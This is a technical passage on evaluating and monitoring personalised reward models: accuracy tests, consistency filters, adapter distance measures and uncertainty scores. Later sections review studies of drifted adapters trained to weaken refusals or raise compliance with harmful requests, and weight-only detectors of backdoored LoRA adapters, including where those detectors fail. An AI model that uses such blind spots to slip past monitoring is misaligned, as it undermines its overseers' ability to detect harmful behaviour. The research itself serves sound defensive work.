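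Comparing two components on the same pairs is harder still, because only reversed pairs, which the two components rank in opposite orders, help. If the user's component and a stranger's disagree on 20% of pairs, 15 pairs will contain about three reversed ones. Even if the user agrees with their own component on all three, that would happen by chance one time in eight. At the same rate of disagreement, a five-point advantage in accuracy would need about 320 held-out pairs to reach two standard errors. With ordinary held-out data, a provider can therefore use the test to judge a method or a large group of users, but rarely one person. To judge one person, the provider would have to ask them about reversed pairs specifically.

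### The fault in LoRe's released code

The largest published gain on real users comes from LoRe, the shared-basis method of Bose and colleagues. They reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for one shared reward model. Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code and got held-out accuracy of about 98%, which is implausibly high for people's choices on contested questions.

The researchers traced this to the preprocessing. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The model could pick the right answer from the punctuation alone. When the researchers formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, about the same as the pretrained reward model's. This fault is separate from the one that discarded the scoring head.

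Eldagla and colleagues report, citing correspondence with LoRe's authors, that the fault affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear, because the published 71.0% is far below 98%, but neither the 71.0% nor the 8.5-point gain can count as evidence until someone reproduces it on clean data. In an independent rerun on PRISM, Cai and colleagues obtained 63.0% for LoRe, slightly below the 64.4% of their single shared model.

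Testing each user's data with another user's component would have exposed the fault. Brackets and quotation marks reveal the answer in the same way for every user, so the other user's component would also have scored about 98%.

Even on corrected data, LoRe's components had largely memorised their training pairs. On Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5% of training pairs and 61% of test pairs correctly, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% and 67%. Each LoRe user's model reproduces that user's training choices almost perfectly, so a detector that measured disagreement on training prompts could misclassify memorised noise as strong individual taste.

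### Studies that report gains

Cai and colleagues report a smaller but more credible gain. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns starting weights that, after one small adjustment to fit some of a user's choices, should predict the rest of that user's choices well. It reached 65.3% on PRISM, but with embeddings from a newer reward model than most of its competitors used. With the same embeddings as the shared model, it reached 64.9%, half a point above that model. The table gives same-embedding figures for each comparison.

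| Method | Data | One shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Community Alignment | 67% | 67% |
| LoRe, as published | PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| LoRe, independent rerun | PRISM | 64.4% | 63.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reddit TL;DR, 100 training pairs per user | 67.8% | 68.8% |

The gain is larger on Reddit TL;DR, where the data suit personalisation better. Its 40 annotators each compared about 3,750 pairs of summaries. The task was always the same, so a preference such as one for longer summaries could affect many of an annotator's choices. Half of the pairs were used for testing, so the standard error of one annotator's accuracy is about one percentage point. The dataset would be well suited to comparing each user's component with other users' components.

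It is less certain that the personal weights produced these gains. The published comparisons are with a separately trained shared model, and the starting weights that Meta Reward Modeling learns may be a better population model. Scoring users at those starting weights, before any adjustment, would settle this. There is some evidence that the adjustment matters, since accuracy for new users rose as the researchers supplied more of those users' choices. But when the researchers trained each user's weights independently, without the learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the shared model. That fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that freely fitted personal weights add nothing.

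Cai and colleagues also report that accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was only 37.9%, which is below chance. Some of these users may have unusual preferences, but selecting people by their test scores also picks out some who scored low by chance. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and 15 test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%. The training method gives extra weight to users it predicts badly, whom the researchers describe as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". Users with unique feedback should get more weight and users with inconsistent feedback should get less, but prediction error alone can't distinguish the two groups.

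Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used a different method and found much more room for personalisation. They collected 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with written criteria for what that user wanted to know. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Without any information about the user, the best reward model they tested chose the right answer at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. A model that saw the user's criteria was right 98% to 99% of the time.

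The benchmark shows that personal criteria can matter a great deal when they are explicit and the answers differ sharply on them. It doesn't show that a provider can infer such criteria from a user's past choices, because each user contributes only one question and the pairs were built to differ. Indirect information about users proved difficult to use. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of personalised reward model and tested them in three subject areas, with and without a profile drawn from the user's history. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

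### Whether the recorded choices are preferences

All these accuracy figures are measured against the user's recorded choices. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that such choices often don't reflect real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

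They propose four checks, each of which compares a person's answers to questions that should get the same response:

- Asking the identical question again later. Large changes suggest that the person has no settled view.
- Asking it in different words. Changes suggest that the person is constructing a view from the wording.
- Showing the same two answers in reverse order. Changes suggest that the person is choosing by position or paying little attention.
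- Asking several questions about the same value. Conflicting answers suggest that the person has no coherent position on it.

None of these checks can catch someone who consistently misunderstands the task, for example by always reading "helpful" as "emotionally supportive".

The researchers applied some of the checks to existing ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests are, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

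These figures probably overstate the problem for reward models trained on comparisons. A person can use the scale differently from day to day and still prefer the same answer in every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than judging an abstract quality.

Asking users to judge the same pairs twice would help explain the null result on personal components. Suppose a user has a settled preference on every pair and reports it correctly with probability q, independently each time. Two answers about the same pair agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If repeated answers agree 82% of the time, q is 0.9, so a perfect model of this user could reach 90% accuracy, and a model that reaches 67% is missing much of the user's preference. If they agree only 56% of the time, q is about 0.67, and no model could do better than about 67%. If q varies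 between pairs, this calculation gives an upper limit on the accuracy a model could reach. Five repeated pairs from each of 200 users would measure average agreement to within about three percentage points, provided users had time to forget their first answers.

### What a consistency filter removes

Discarding the least consistent annotators before fitting a model can change the pooled judgement. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Their inconsistency therefore doesn't cancel out like random noise, and removing them makes the pooled judgement stricter.

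It is unknown whether the stricter judgement is more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale. Two ratings from an annotator who scores near 100 have much less room to differ by 15 points than two from an annotator who uses the middle of the scale, so a filter could remove people for holding moderate views.

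The study found that demographic and ideological traits barely predicted inconsistency, which is some reassurance that a filter wouldn't single out one social group. But a filter can also single out people who share a minority opinion, and this one mostly removes those who see less harm.

The checks also depend on which questions the researchers consider equivalent. They treated two requests about reverse-engineering software as the same, although one asked how a security researcher would do it "without exploiting" the weaknesses and the other asked for detailed steps. About 22% of the people who rated both gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Some were probably careless, but a security professional could have good reasons for rating the two differently.

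Filtering also changes the population model that a drift detector uses as its reference. In the earlier example of a 90% majority and a 10% minority, the population model was 0.54 away from the minority and 0.06 away from the majority. If a filter removes half the minority and none of the majority, the minority's distance grows to 0.57 and the majority's falls to 0.03. The remaining minority users then look more deviant because the filter has removed people who agreed with them.

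A safer check repeats the same pairs and compares each user's answers only with their own earlier ones. The result affects only how far the provider trusts that user's personal component, and their choices stay in the population fit. Someone who repeatedly rejects tables has a stable preference, even if few people share it. When a user's answers change, asking again does less harm than a wrong exclusion.

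## Experiments on distance between adapters

The tests described so far all need answers for the reward models to score, and some also need the user's time, but comparing weights needs neither. A provider already stores every user's personal component, so it could compare thousands of them overnight and look for outliers. However, very different weights can produce the same rewards, and similar weights can produce different ones.

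### Different weights, identical rewards

The earlier example of doubling V and halving all the weights is one case of a general ambiguity in shared-basis models. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR, and w and d_u with R⁻¹w and R⁻¹d_u, leaves every reward unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues prove that their fitting objective doesn't change either, because the likelihood and the penalties depend only on the products Vw and Vd_u, so the data don't favour one version over another.

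This makes raw user vectors useless for ranking users. The user with d_u = (−0.4, 0.6) and another with (0.7, 0.1) look almost equally unusual, with deviations of length 0.72 and 0.71. Multiplying the first column of V by 10 and dividing everyone's first weight by 10 leaves every reward unchanged, but the deviations become (−0.04, 0.6) and (0.07, 0.1), with lengths of 0.60 and 0.12. The first user now looks about five times as unusual as the second.

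Two LoRA adapters can contain different matrices but make the same change to a model. An adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix, and *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) points out that (BR)(R⁻¹A) is the same product for any invertible matrix R. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) concludes that any measure of similarity must treat B and BR as identical. *W2T* (2026) removes the ambiguity by converting each adapter to a standard form based on the singular values of BA.

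The simplest solution is to measure distances between the products BA. For two adapters whose updates have been scaled to length one, the distance is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine between the updates. The provider doesn't have to write out the full updates, because the inner product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), and for rank-8 adapters both bracketed products are 8 by 8 matrices.

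### Adapters at right angles

Even when computed on the products BA, a cosine near zero doesn't show that two adapters learned different things. LoRA training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) work out what happens if two adapters receive the same training signal G but start from different random A matrices. While A stays near its starting value, each update is roughly proportional to GAᵀA, the part of G that falls within r random directions out of d. Two random sets of 8 directions out of 4,096 hardly overlap, so the cosine between the updates is about r/d, or 0.002.

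The researchers trained one adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles and found a mean cosine of 0.0066 over all 11,175 pairs. This small value does not show that the adapters are unrelated, because it is nearly four times the reference value for identical training signals, which averages 0.0018 over the layers.

Other training set-ups give very different baselines. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a mean absolute cosine of 0.424 between adapters trained on the same model and task with different seeds. A provider therefore can't take a baseline cosine from the literature, but it can probably avoid much of the problem by starting every user's adapter from the same random A matrix.

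### Angle and behaviour in reward models

The best evidence on reward models themselves comes from Eldagla and colleagues, who compared the population direction, Vw, with the scoring head of the pretrained reward model. Both are lists of 4,096 weights applied to the same embeddings, so neither the choice of R nor a random A affects the comparison. On PRISM, the two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.012, but their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.63. On Community Alignment, the cosine was 0.055 and the correlation was 0.75.

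The researchers then removed the population direction's small component along the pretrained head. On Community Alignment, that component made up 0.3% of the direction's squared length, but removing it reduced the score correlation from 0.75 to 0.08. On PRISM, removing it left two directions at exactly 90 degrees, but their scores still had a correlation of 0.55.

These results are possible because embeddings of answers vary much more in some directions than in others. Cosine similarity treats all 4,096 directions equally, including those in which real answers hardly differ. A small weight on a direction with large variation can determine most rankings.

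### A distance weighted by how answers differ

The remedy is to weight each direction by how much answers vary along it. Let Δ be the difference between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model with direction v gives them a score gap of Δ·v. Which answer comes first is arbitrary, so with random order Δ averages zero, and its covariance matrix is Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ]. For two directions v₁ and v₂, the average squared difference between their score gaps is

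E[(Δ·v₁ − Δ·v₂)²] = (v₁ − v₂)ᵀ Σ (v₁ − v₂),

and the correlation between the gaps is

ρ = v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ × v₂ᵀΣv₂).

The square root of the first expression is the covariance-weighted distance. Ordinary distance and cosine are the special case where Σ is the identity matrix, meaning that answers vary equally in every direction. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses the same kind of norm to bound the error of a fitted Bradley-Terry reward. The norm suits that purpose because comparisons provide little information about the weight on a feature that rarely differs between answers.

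For a personal component, v₁ − v₂ is Vd_u, so the squared distance is d_uᵀMd_u, with M = VᵀΣV. For a model with eight partial scores, M is an 8 by 8 matrix that the provider computes once and applies to every user. The distance doesn't depend on the choice of R, because replacing V with VR turns M into RᵀMR and multiplies the user's weights by R⁻¹, so the factors of R cancel.

The correlation also gives an estimate of the disagreement rate. If the two score gaps follow a centred Gaussian distribution, the models rank a random pair in opposite orders with probability

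arccos(ρ)/π.

This is Sheppard's formula, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof. Two Gaussian gaps with correlation ρ behave like the projections of one random point in the plane onto two lines at an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The projections have opposite signs when it falls in either of two wedges of angle θ, which happens with probability 2θ/2π = θ/π.

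Suppose answers vary along two features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One model has direction (1, 0) and another has (0.1, 0.995). Their cosine is 0.1, which would imply 47% disagreement if both features varied equally. But the second model's weight of 0.1 applies to the feature with ten times the spread, so each feature contributes about half the variance of that model's score gaps. The two models' score gaps therefore have a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreement rate is 25%.

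For the PRISM directions, a correlation of 0.63 gives a disagreement rate of about 28%, whereas putting the raw cosine into the formula gives almost 50%. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) proves the raw-cosine version for inputs spread evenly over all directions, but these embeddings are clearly not spread evenly.

The 28% is calculated, not measured, because Eldagla and colleagues don't report how many pairs the two directions reversed. The Gaussian assumption can also fail badly. Suppose two models agree perfectly on 5% of pairs, where the gaps are ten times the usual size, and are unrelated on the rest. The correlation is 0.84, so the formula predicts 18% disagreement, but the true rate is 47.5%. A provider that has the answers should count reversed pairs directly. The formula is mainly useful for explaining why a cosine misleads, and the matrix M is mainly useful for screening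 many users quickly.

Rare subjects such as self-harm barely affect a Σ computed from ordinary traffic, so the provider should also compute a separate M from pairs on each sensitive subject.

### How stable a fitted direction is

A distance also needs a baseline measured when preferences haven't changed. Eldagla and colleagues refitted their model on 941 Community Alignment users with ten seeds. After 10,000 training iterations, the population directions had an average cosine of 0.9999, which fits the expectation that a shared-basis model should hardly depend on the seed. After 1,500 iterations, accuracy on held-out pairs was only about 0.2 percentage points lower, but the average cosine was 0.82 and some pairs of seeds were as low as 0.68, so unfinished training can look like divergence.

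Changing the data had a larger effect. Five different splits into training and test data gave an average cosine of 0.865. Directions fitted to two separate halves of the users had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and both directions predicted one half's choices almost equally well. The table includes these halves and the directions fitted to the two datasets, with disagreement rates calculated using Sheppard's formula.

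| Directions compared | Cosine | Implied disagreement | Score correlation | Implied disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population and pretrained head, PRISM | 0.012 | 50% | 0.63 | 28% |
| Population and pretrained head, Community Alignment | 0.055 | 48% | 0.75 | 23% |
| Two halves of Community Alignment users | 0.37 | 38% | 0.92 | 12% |
| PRISM population and Community Alignment population | 0.033 | 49% | 0.61 | 29% |

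A provider that set its threshold only from the variation between seeds would raise an alarm whenever it refitted the population model on different users. The two halves look like quite different populations when compared by cosine, but their scores show that they are very similar.

Individual users' directions had an average cosine of 0.9998 across seeds and 0.865 across splits, the same as for the population to within rounding. This doesn't show that the personal part is stable, because each user's total direction, V(w + d_u), consists mostly of the population direction and would be stable even if the personal part were noise. If each refit produced a deviation a tenth as long as the population direction, at right angles to it and to the deviations from other refits, the total directions would still have a cosine of 0.99. A stability test should therefore compare the deviations, Vd_u, on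 their own.

### What adapters on language models record

No one seems to have published measurements of the distance between per-user adapters on reward models. The closest evidence comes from policy adapters, which change the language model that writes the answers.

In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared separately trained adapters for 49 to 101 users on each of four tasks to see how much of a user's adapter is personal. They identified the 32 output directions, out of 4,096, that one group of users' updates used most. Those directions contained 54% to 68% of the squared size of other users' updates, compared with 0.78% for 32 random directions.

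They then shuffled the training examples among invented users and trained adapters for them. The 32 directions from the invented users still contained 38% to 54% of real users' updates, so most of the overlap doesn't depend on which examples came from the same person. Strong overlap with other users' adapters is therefore weak evidence that someone has ordinary preferences, because training on the same task produces much of it.

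Sui and colleagues also measured how much each shared direction helped on individual queries. On two classification tasks, differences between queries from the same user accounted for 83% and 61% of the variation in this benefit. A single distance per user averages over these differences, so it can't show which queries an adapter matters for.

This work suggests a way to extend the covariance-weighted distance to adapters deep inside a network, where no fixed embedding applies. The researchers used gradients to predict how the loss would change if they removed one direction from an adapter, then removed it and measured the actual change. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.998 on both tasks. A provider could use the gradients of a reward model's score gaps in the same way, though an approximation that works for one direction might fail for a whole adapter.

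Pulici and colleagues tested whether adapters that are close in weight space behave alike. For each of 30 articles, they picked the nearest of 120 adapters trained on other articles. The nearest adapter came from the same subject area in 26 cases, compared with 5 expected by chance. Yet it recalled the article's facts no better than a random adapter did. The difference was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.038 to 0.075. The test was too small to rule out a benefit nearly as large as the 0.091 advantage of the article's own adapter over a random one.

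When an adapter was trained on one article's text and another article's questions, its distances to other adapters depended on the text rather than the questions. If reward adapters behave similarly, a drift detector could treat a user who asks mainly about tropical diseases as an outlier because of the subject, even if their preferences about answers are ordinary. The effect may be weaker in reward adapters, since training on comparisons depends on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, whereas the adapters in this experiment learned to predict every word of the text.

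### Paul's experiment on harmful adapters

The closest study to a drift detector is by Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. It asks whether weights alone can show what someone trained an adapter to do. Paul made 38 rank-8 policy adapters for a language model with 3 billion parameters:

- 10 "healthy" adapters, trained to imitate the preferred answers in a public preference dataset.
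- 8 trained to prefer the more harmful answer in each pair.
- 6 trained to prefer the less helpful answer.
- 10 built by inserting a direction into the weights without any training, a method called steering. Six were meant to weaken refusals and four to increase sycophancy.
- 4 left over from an earlier trial.

The harmful and unhelpful adapters came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

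For each layer, Paul measured the update's size, its shape (how evenly its strength is spread over several directions) and its direction relative to the average healthy adapter. The results are in AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In a pilot with six adapters, size did not distinguish the two DPO objectives (AUC 0.275, below chance), while shape separated them perfectly (AUC 1.00). With the full set of measures, the main study separated healthy from drifted adapters perfectly, and also every pair of the four main groups, with direction the most informative measure. An earlier trial shows how a size threshold can fail. After 600 training steps, the size and shape of the harmful adapter's update, averaged over layers, were within 4% of the healthy average, although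 its behaviour had diverged the most.

These perfect scores come from very small test sets, with two to five adapters per group. The comparison between the harmful and unhelpful objectives used only five test adapters. If they were split three to two, a detector that ranked them at random would get a perfect score one time in ten. The test adapters were also closely related to the training adapters, because the DPO runs shared a seed and settings, and runs with the same objective differed mainly in the number of training steps.

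A more serious problem with the design is that every healthy adapter came from imitation training and every drifted one from DPO or steering, so a detector could separate them by training method alone. The study had no healthy adapter trained with DPO on the original preferences, which would have tested this. Comparing the two DPO objectives avoids the problem, but the prompts also differed, and Pulici and colleagues' results suggest that subject matter alone can leave a trace.

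When trained on DPO adapters, the detector failed completely on steering adapters. It rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. But the steering adapters produced incoherent text at every strength. The result therefore shows that such a detector can rate an unfamiliar kind of change as safe, but not whether it would transfer between two training methods that both work.

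Paul also used 330 harmful requests to test whether the drift score predicts behaviour. The harmful adapters complied with 26.6% of the requests on average, the unhelpful ones with 15.3% and the healthy ones with 11.2%. Over the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between drift score and compliance was 0.72. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between two clusters, since healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and DPO adapters near 0.999. The unhelpful adapters got nearly the same drift scores as the harmful ones but were only slightly more compliant than the healthy ones, so a provider using this score would treat harmful and unhelpful adapters as equally dangerous.

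Within the harmful group, the size of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Size may therefore be a reasonable guide to severity once the provider knows the kind of drift. In this group, a larger update mainly meant more steps on the same harmful data.

### Detecting backdoors from weights

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. Security researchers look for backdoors in weights because they usually don't know the trigger and so can't test for it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes the size and shape of each adapter's updates with 20 numbers. Its detector correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters in each of three model families.

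The detector needed labelled examples of both clean and malicious adapters for every family, and the researchers assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector and so doesn't try to evade it. It raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would be far too high for a service with a million users.

Evidence on whether detectors transfer is mixed. *PEFTGuard* (2024), an earlier detector, reports that it works on adapter types, ranks and attacks it wasn't trained on. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that the AUC of a weight statistic fell from 1.00 on one base model to 0.65 on a larger one, where differences between seeds outweighed the effect of the backdoor. It also found that thresholds didn't carry over between ranks.

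Weight-only detection is attractive when someone has to screen thousands of strangers' adapters without running them. Personalised reward models differ from this setting in two ways. The provider trains every adapter itself, so an attacker controls only the recorded choices, not the weights. The provider can also easily score a fixed set of answer pairs with each user's reward model. Comparing weights would therefore be useful only if it detected something those pairs miss, such as a change on prompts nobody thought to include.

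### What to test on reward adapters

A missing experiment is to train per-user reward adapters on known preferences and test which distance measures can identify the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues' design would be a convenient place to start, because all users share one of the two thin matrices, which makes their updates easier to compare. Some simulated users would have harmless minority tastes, such as a preference for plain sentences, while others would reward flattery, reward unsafe answers or choose at random. All groups should judge the same prompts, supply the same number of comparisons and go through the same training, so that a detector can't succeed by picking up differences in subject, amount of data or training method.

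Each user's adapter would need to be refitted several times to give a baseline. Testing should also include kinds of harmful drift that the detector never saw in training, given how Paul's detector treated the steering adapters. The number of harmless users matters as much as the number of harmful ones. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless users, even if there are no false alarms, and users with minority tastes need a separate group of that size.

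The baseline is the plain disagreement rate on held-out pairs. A provider has little reason to inspect the weights unless raw distance, covariance-weighted distance or Paul's shape and direction measures catch harmful users whom the baseline misses, at the same false-alarm rate.

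## Experiments on out-of-distribution and uncertainty scores

Disagreement rates and adapter distances measure how much two reward models differ, but not whether either model's scores on a given prompt are reliable. Out-of-distribution scores flag unfamiliar inputs, and uncertainty scores estimate how much a model's output could change with unlimited data. Either score can be high for three reasons, each of which calls for a different response.

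Suppose someone asks about Old Norse grammar. The population model and every personalised model may score the answers inaccurately, because the topic hardly appears in the training data. Now suppose a newcomer who has compared only six pairs of recipes asks for legal advice. The population model was trained on plenty of legal answers, but the newcomer's personal component was trained on none. The screen-reader user has made several hundred comparisons and asks ordinary questions. A score can still flag this user for having unusual tastes, even though there is enough data to estimate those tastes well. Only the newcomer's case bears directly on the personalised model, because there the provider is applying a personal component to a kind of request that its few training pairs don't cover.

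### Energy, Mahalanobis distance and ensemble spread

For answers A and B to a prompt x, the energy score is

S = −ln(exp r(x,A) + exp r(x,B)).

Researchers treat a higher energy score as a sign of less familiar text. The score comes from classification, where a model's output for a class rises as an input looks more like that class's training examples. A reward model's output rises with the quality of the answer instead, so two bad answers to an ordinary prompt also get a high score.

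With the earlier rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, which give A a 73% chance, S is −2.31. Adding 5 to both rewards changes S to −7.31 but leaves the 73% unchanged. The provider therefore has to standardise the offset before comparing energy scores between users or model versions, for example by subtracting each model's average reward on a fixed set of reference answers.

Subtracting a separate average for each prompt would remove too much information. If the gap between the two rewards is g, the centred rewards are g/2 and −g/2, and S becomes −ln(2 cosh(g/2)), which depends only on how confident the model is in its choice. Anything else the energy score detects comes from the average of the two rewards, which the training loss does not determine. A personal component can shift that average without changing any preference.

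The Mahalanobis distance uses embeddings instead of rewards. If the training embeddings have mean μ and covariance matrix C, the distance of a new embedding z is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)).

D(z) measures distance in each direction relative to the standard deviation of the training data. A step of 3 counts as 1 where the standard deviation is 3, and as 6 where it is 0.5. With a frozen language model, D(z) is the same for every user, so it can detect an unfamiliar prompt but not an overstretched personal component. A provider could compute the same distance on users' weights, but that would pick out unusual people.

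Ensemble spread is the standard deviation of the scores that K separately fitted models give the same answer:

u(x,y) = √(Σₖ (rₖ(x,y) − r̄(x,y))² / (K − 1)).

The offset can also inflate the spread between models. If one model scores two answers 12 and 11 and another scores them 2 and 1, the spread is 7.1 for each answer, even though both models prefer the first answer by exactly one point. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* by training a model directly on pairs of answers. A simpler solution is to measure the spread of the score gap, rₖ(x,A) − rₖ(x,B), across models. To test a personal component, the provider should refit that component while keeping the population part fixed.

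### Translated and scrambled text

In an early baseline study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) adapted the energy score to reward models. They tested one public reward model on human comparisons of English summaries, then machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column uses the usual threshold for such detectors, which flags 5% of the English pairs.

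| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection AUC | Translated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points | – | – |
| Source text | 70.3% | 10.8 points | 0.63 | 29% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0 points | 0.73 | 29% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points | 0.77 | 40% |

Unfamiliar answers reduced accuracy much more than unfamiliar prompts did, and they were somewhat easier to detect. Even so, the detector missed 60% of the pairs in which both the prompt and the answers were in another language. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the translation software, which can make two summaries harder to tell apart.

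LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed only a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed many words in the answers, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on clean text. The energy score detected heavy changes more easily than light ones, so it was least useful on slightly unfamiliar answers, where the model was most overconfident. Results on the translated text resembled those on text with about 15% of its words changed.

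### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to attach uncertainty to a reward model:

- Twenty small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model.
- Eight LoRA adapters, each with its own scoring head.
- One language model trained by DPO, scored twenty times with different parts of its final embedding switched off at random.
- One linear scoring head with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights.

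The first three methods use the spread formula. The linear head uses

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ ΔΔᵀ + λI,

where z is the embedding of an answer and the sum runs over the embedding differences Δ between the answers in each training pair. The constant λ sets how strongly the method assumes small weights before it sees any data. This is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, and it is large in directions along which the training answers rarely differed.

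Each method gives an answer a confidence interval, r ± βu. The intervals for two answers, A and B, also give a plausible range for the probability that A is preferred. The highest probability uses the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lowest uses the bottom of A's and the top of B's. The study calls a prediction confident when the two intervals don't overlap. The multiplier β is set to 2 for the small networks and 0.5 for the linear head, so "confident" doesn't correspond to any fixed probability.

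The confident-but-wrong rate is the share of all test pairs on which a model is confident and picks the wrong answer. If a model is confident on 80 of 200 pairs and wrong on 6 of those, the rate is 3%, but 7.5% of its confident predictions are wrong. A provider deciding whether to trust a confident prediction needs the second figure. A model that is never confident has a rate of zero, so the study's ranking score also rewards confident, correct answers.

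The researchers trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout. Model size and the starting model mattered most. Starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling helped, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident. As models grew, the share of confident, correct predictions rose faster than the confident-but-wrong rate fell.

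The linear head did best in most settings, which is encouraging because it closely resembles a shared-basis personalised model, although the study didn't fit any per-user models. For comparing two answers, the provider should also replace z with Δ in the formula for u. H contains only differences between answers, so the part of z that depends only on the prompt may keep nearly all its initial uncertainty, even though it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

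### Uncertainty about one user's weights

Shenfeld and colleagues apply nearly the same formula to a single user. If φ is the difference in partial scores between two answers, their uncertainty is proportional to

√(φᵀH_u⁻¹φ), with H_u = Σ p(1 − p)φφᵀ + λI.

Here the sum covers only that user's comparisons, and p is the model's predicted probability for each one. Suppose a user has compared ten pairs that differ by 1 on the first of two partial scores and not at all on the second. With p near one half and λ = 1, the uncertainty for another such pair is 0.53. For a pair that differs by 1 on only the second score, it is 1, the same as before the user made any choices. Ninety more comparisons like the first ten would lower the 0.53 to 0.20 but leave the 1 unchanged, so requiring a minimum number of comparisons is a poor substitute for an uncertainty score.

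Shenfeld and colleagues use the formula to choose which pair to show the user next. Their theorem gives a guaranteed interval only after multiplying the formula's result by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of partial scores, and e⁸ is about 3,000. A provider can rank pairs by this uncertainty, but the guaranteed interval is too wide to serve as a realistic margin of error.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more practical intervals. It infers a user's weights on 16 to 29 fixed reward scores and uses those weights to merge policy adapters. In simulations, its 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But the simulated users followed the method's assumptions exactly, and intervals computed before any comparisons had similar coverage and width. The coverage therefore doesn't show that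 the model learned much from 25 comparisons.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a Gaussian distribution whose width σ_u measures uncertainty. On PRISM, the paper's model had a calibration error of 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for a shared model. On Reddit TL;DR, with 150 training pairs per user, its error was slightly higher than the shared model's, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6.

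The paper presents case studies in which the width reflects both scarce data and varied taste. A user with three consistent comparisons had a width of 0.75. Of two users with ten comparisons each, the one whose choices covered five styles had a larger width than the one whose choices covered two. The formula gives reason to doubt that the width reflects varied taste, because it sets 1/σ_u² to the sum of 1/σᵢ² over the user's comparisons, and the model computes each σᵢ from one comparison alone. Two choices that point in opposite directions can therefore give the same width as two that agree. Asking the user to judge the same pairs again is a better test for conflicting choices.

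### Using uncertainty as a gate

An uncertainty score is most useful for deciding when to trust the other signals. When uncertainty is high, a reversed pair is weak evidence of drift, and the provider should collect more data before acting on it.

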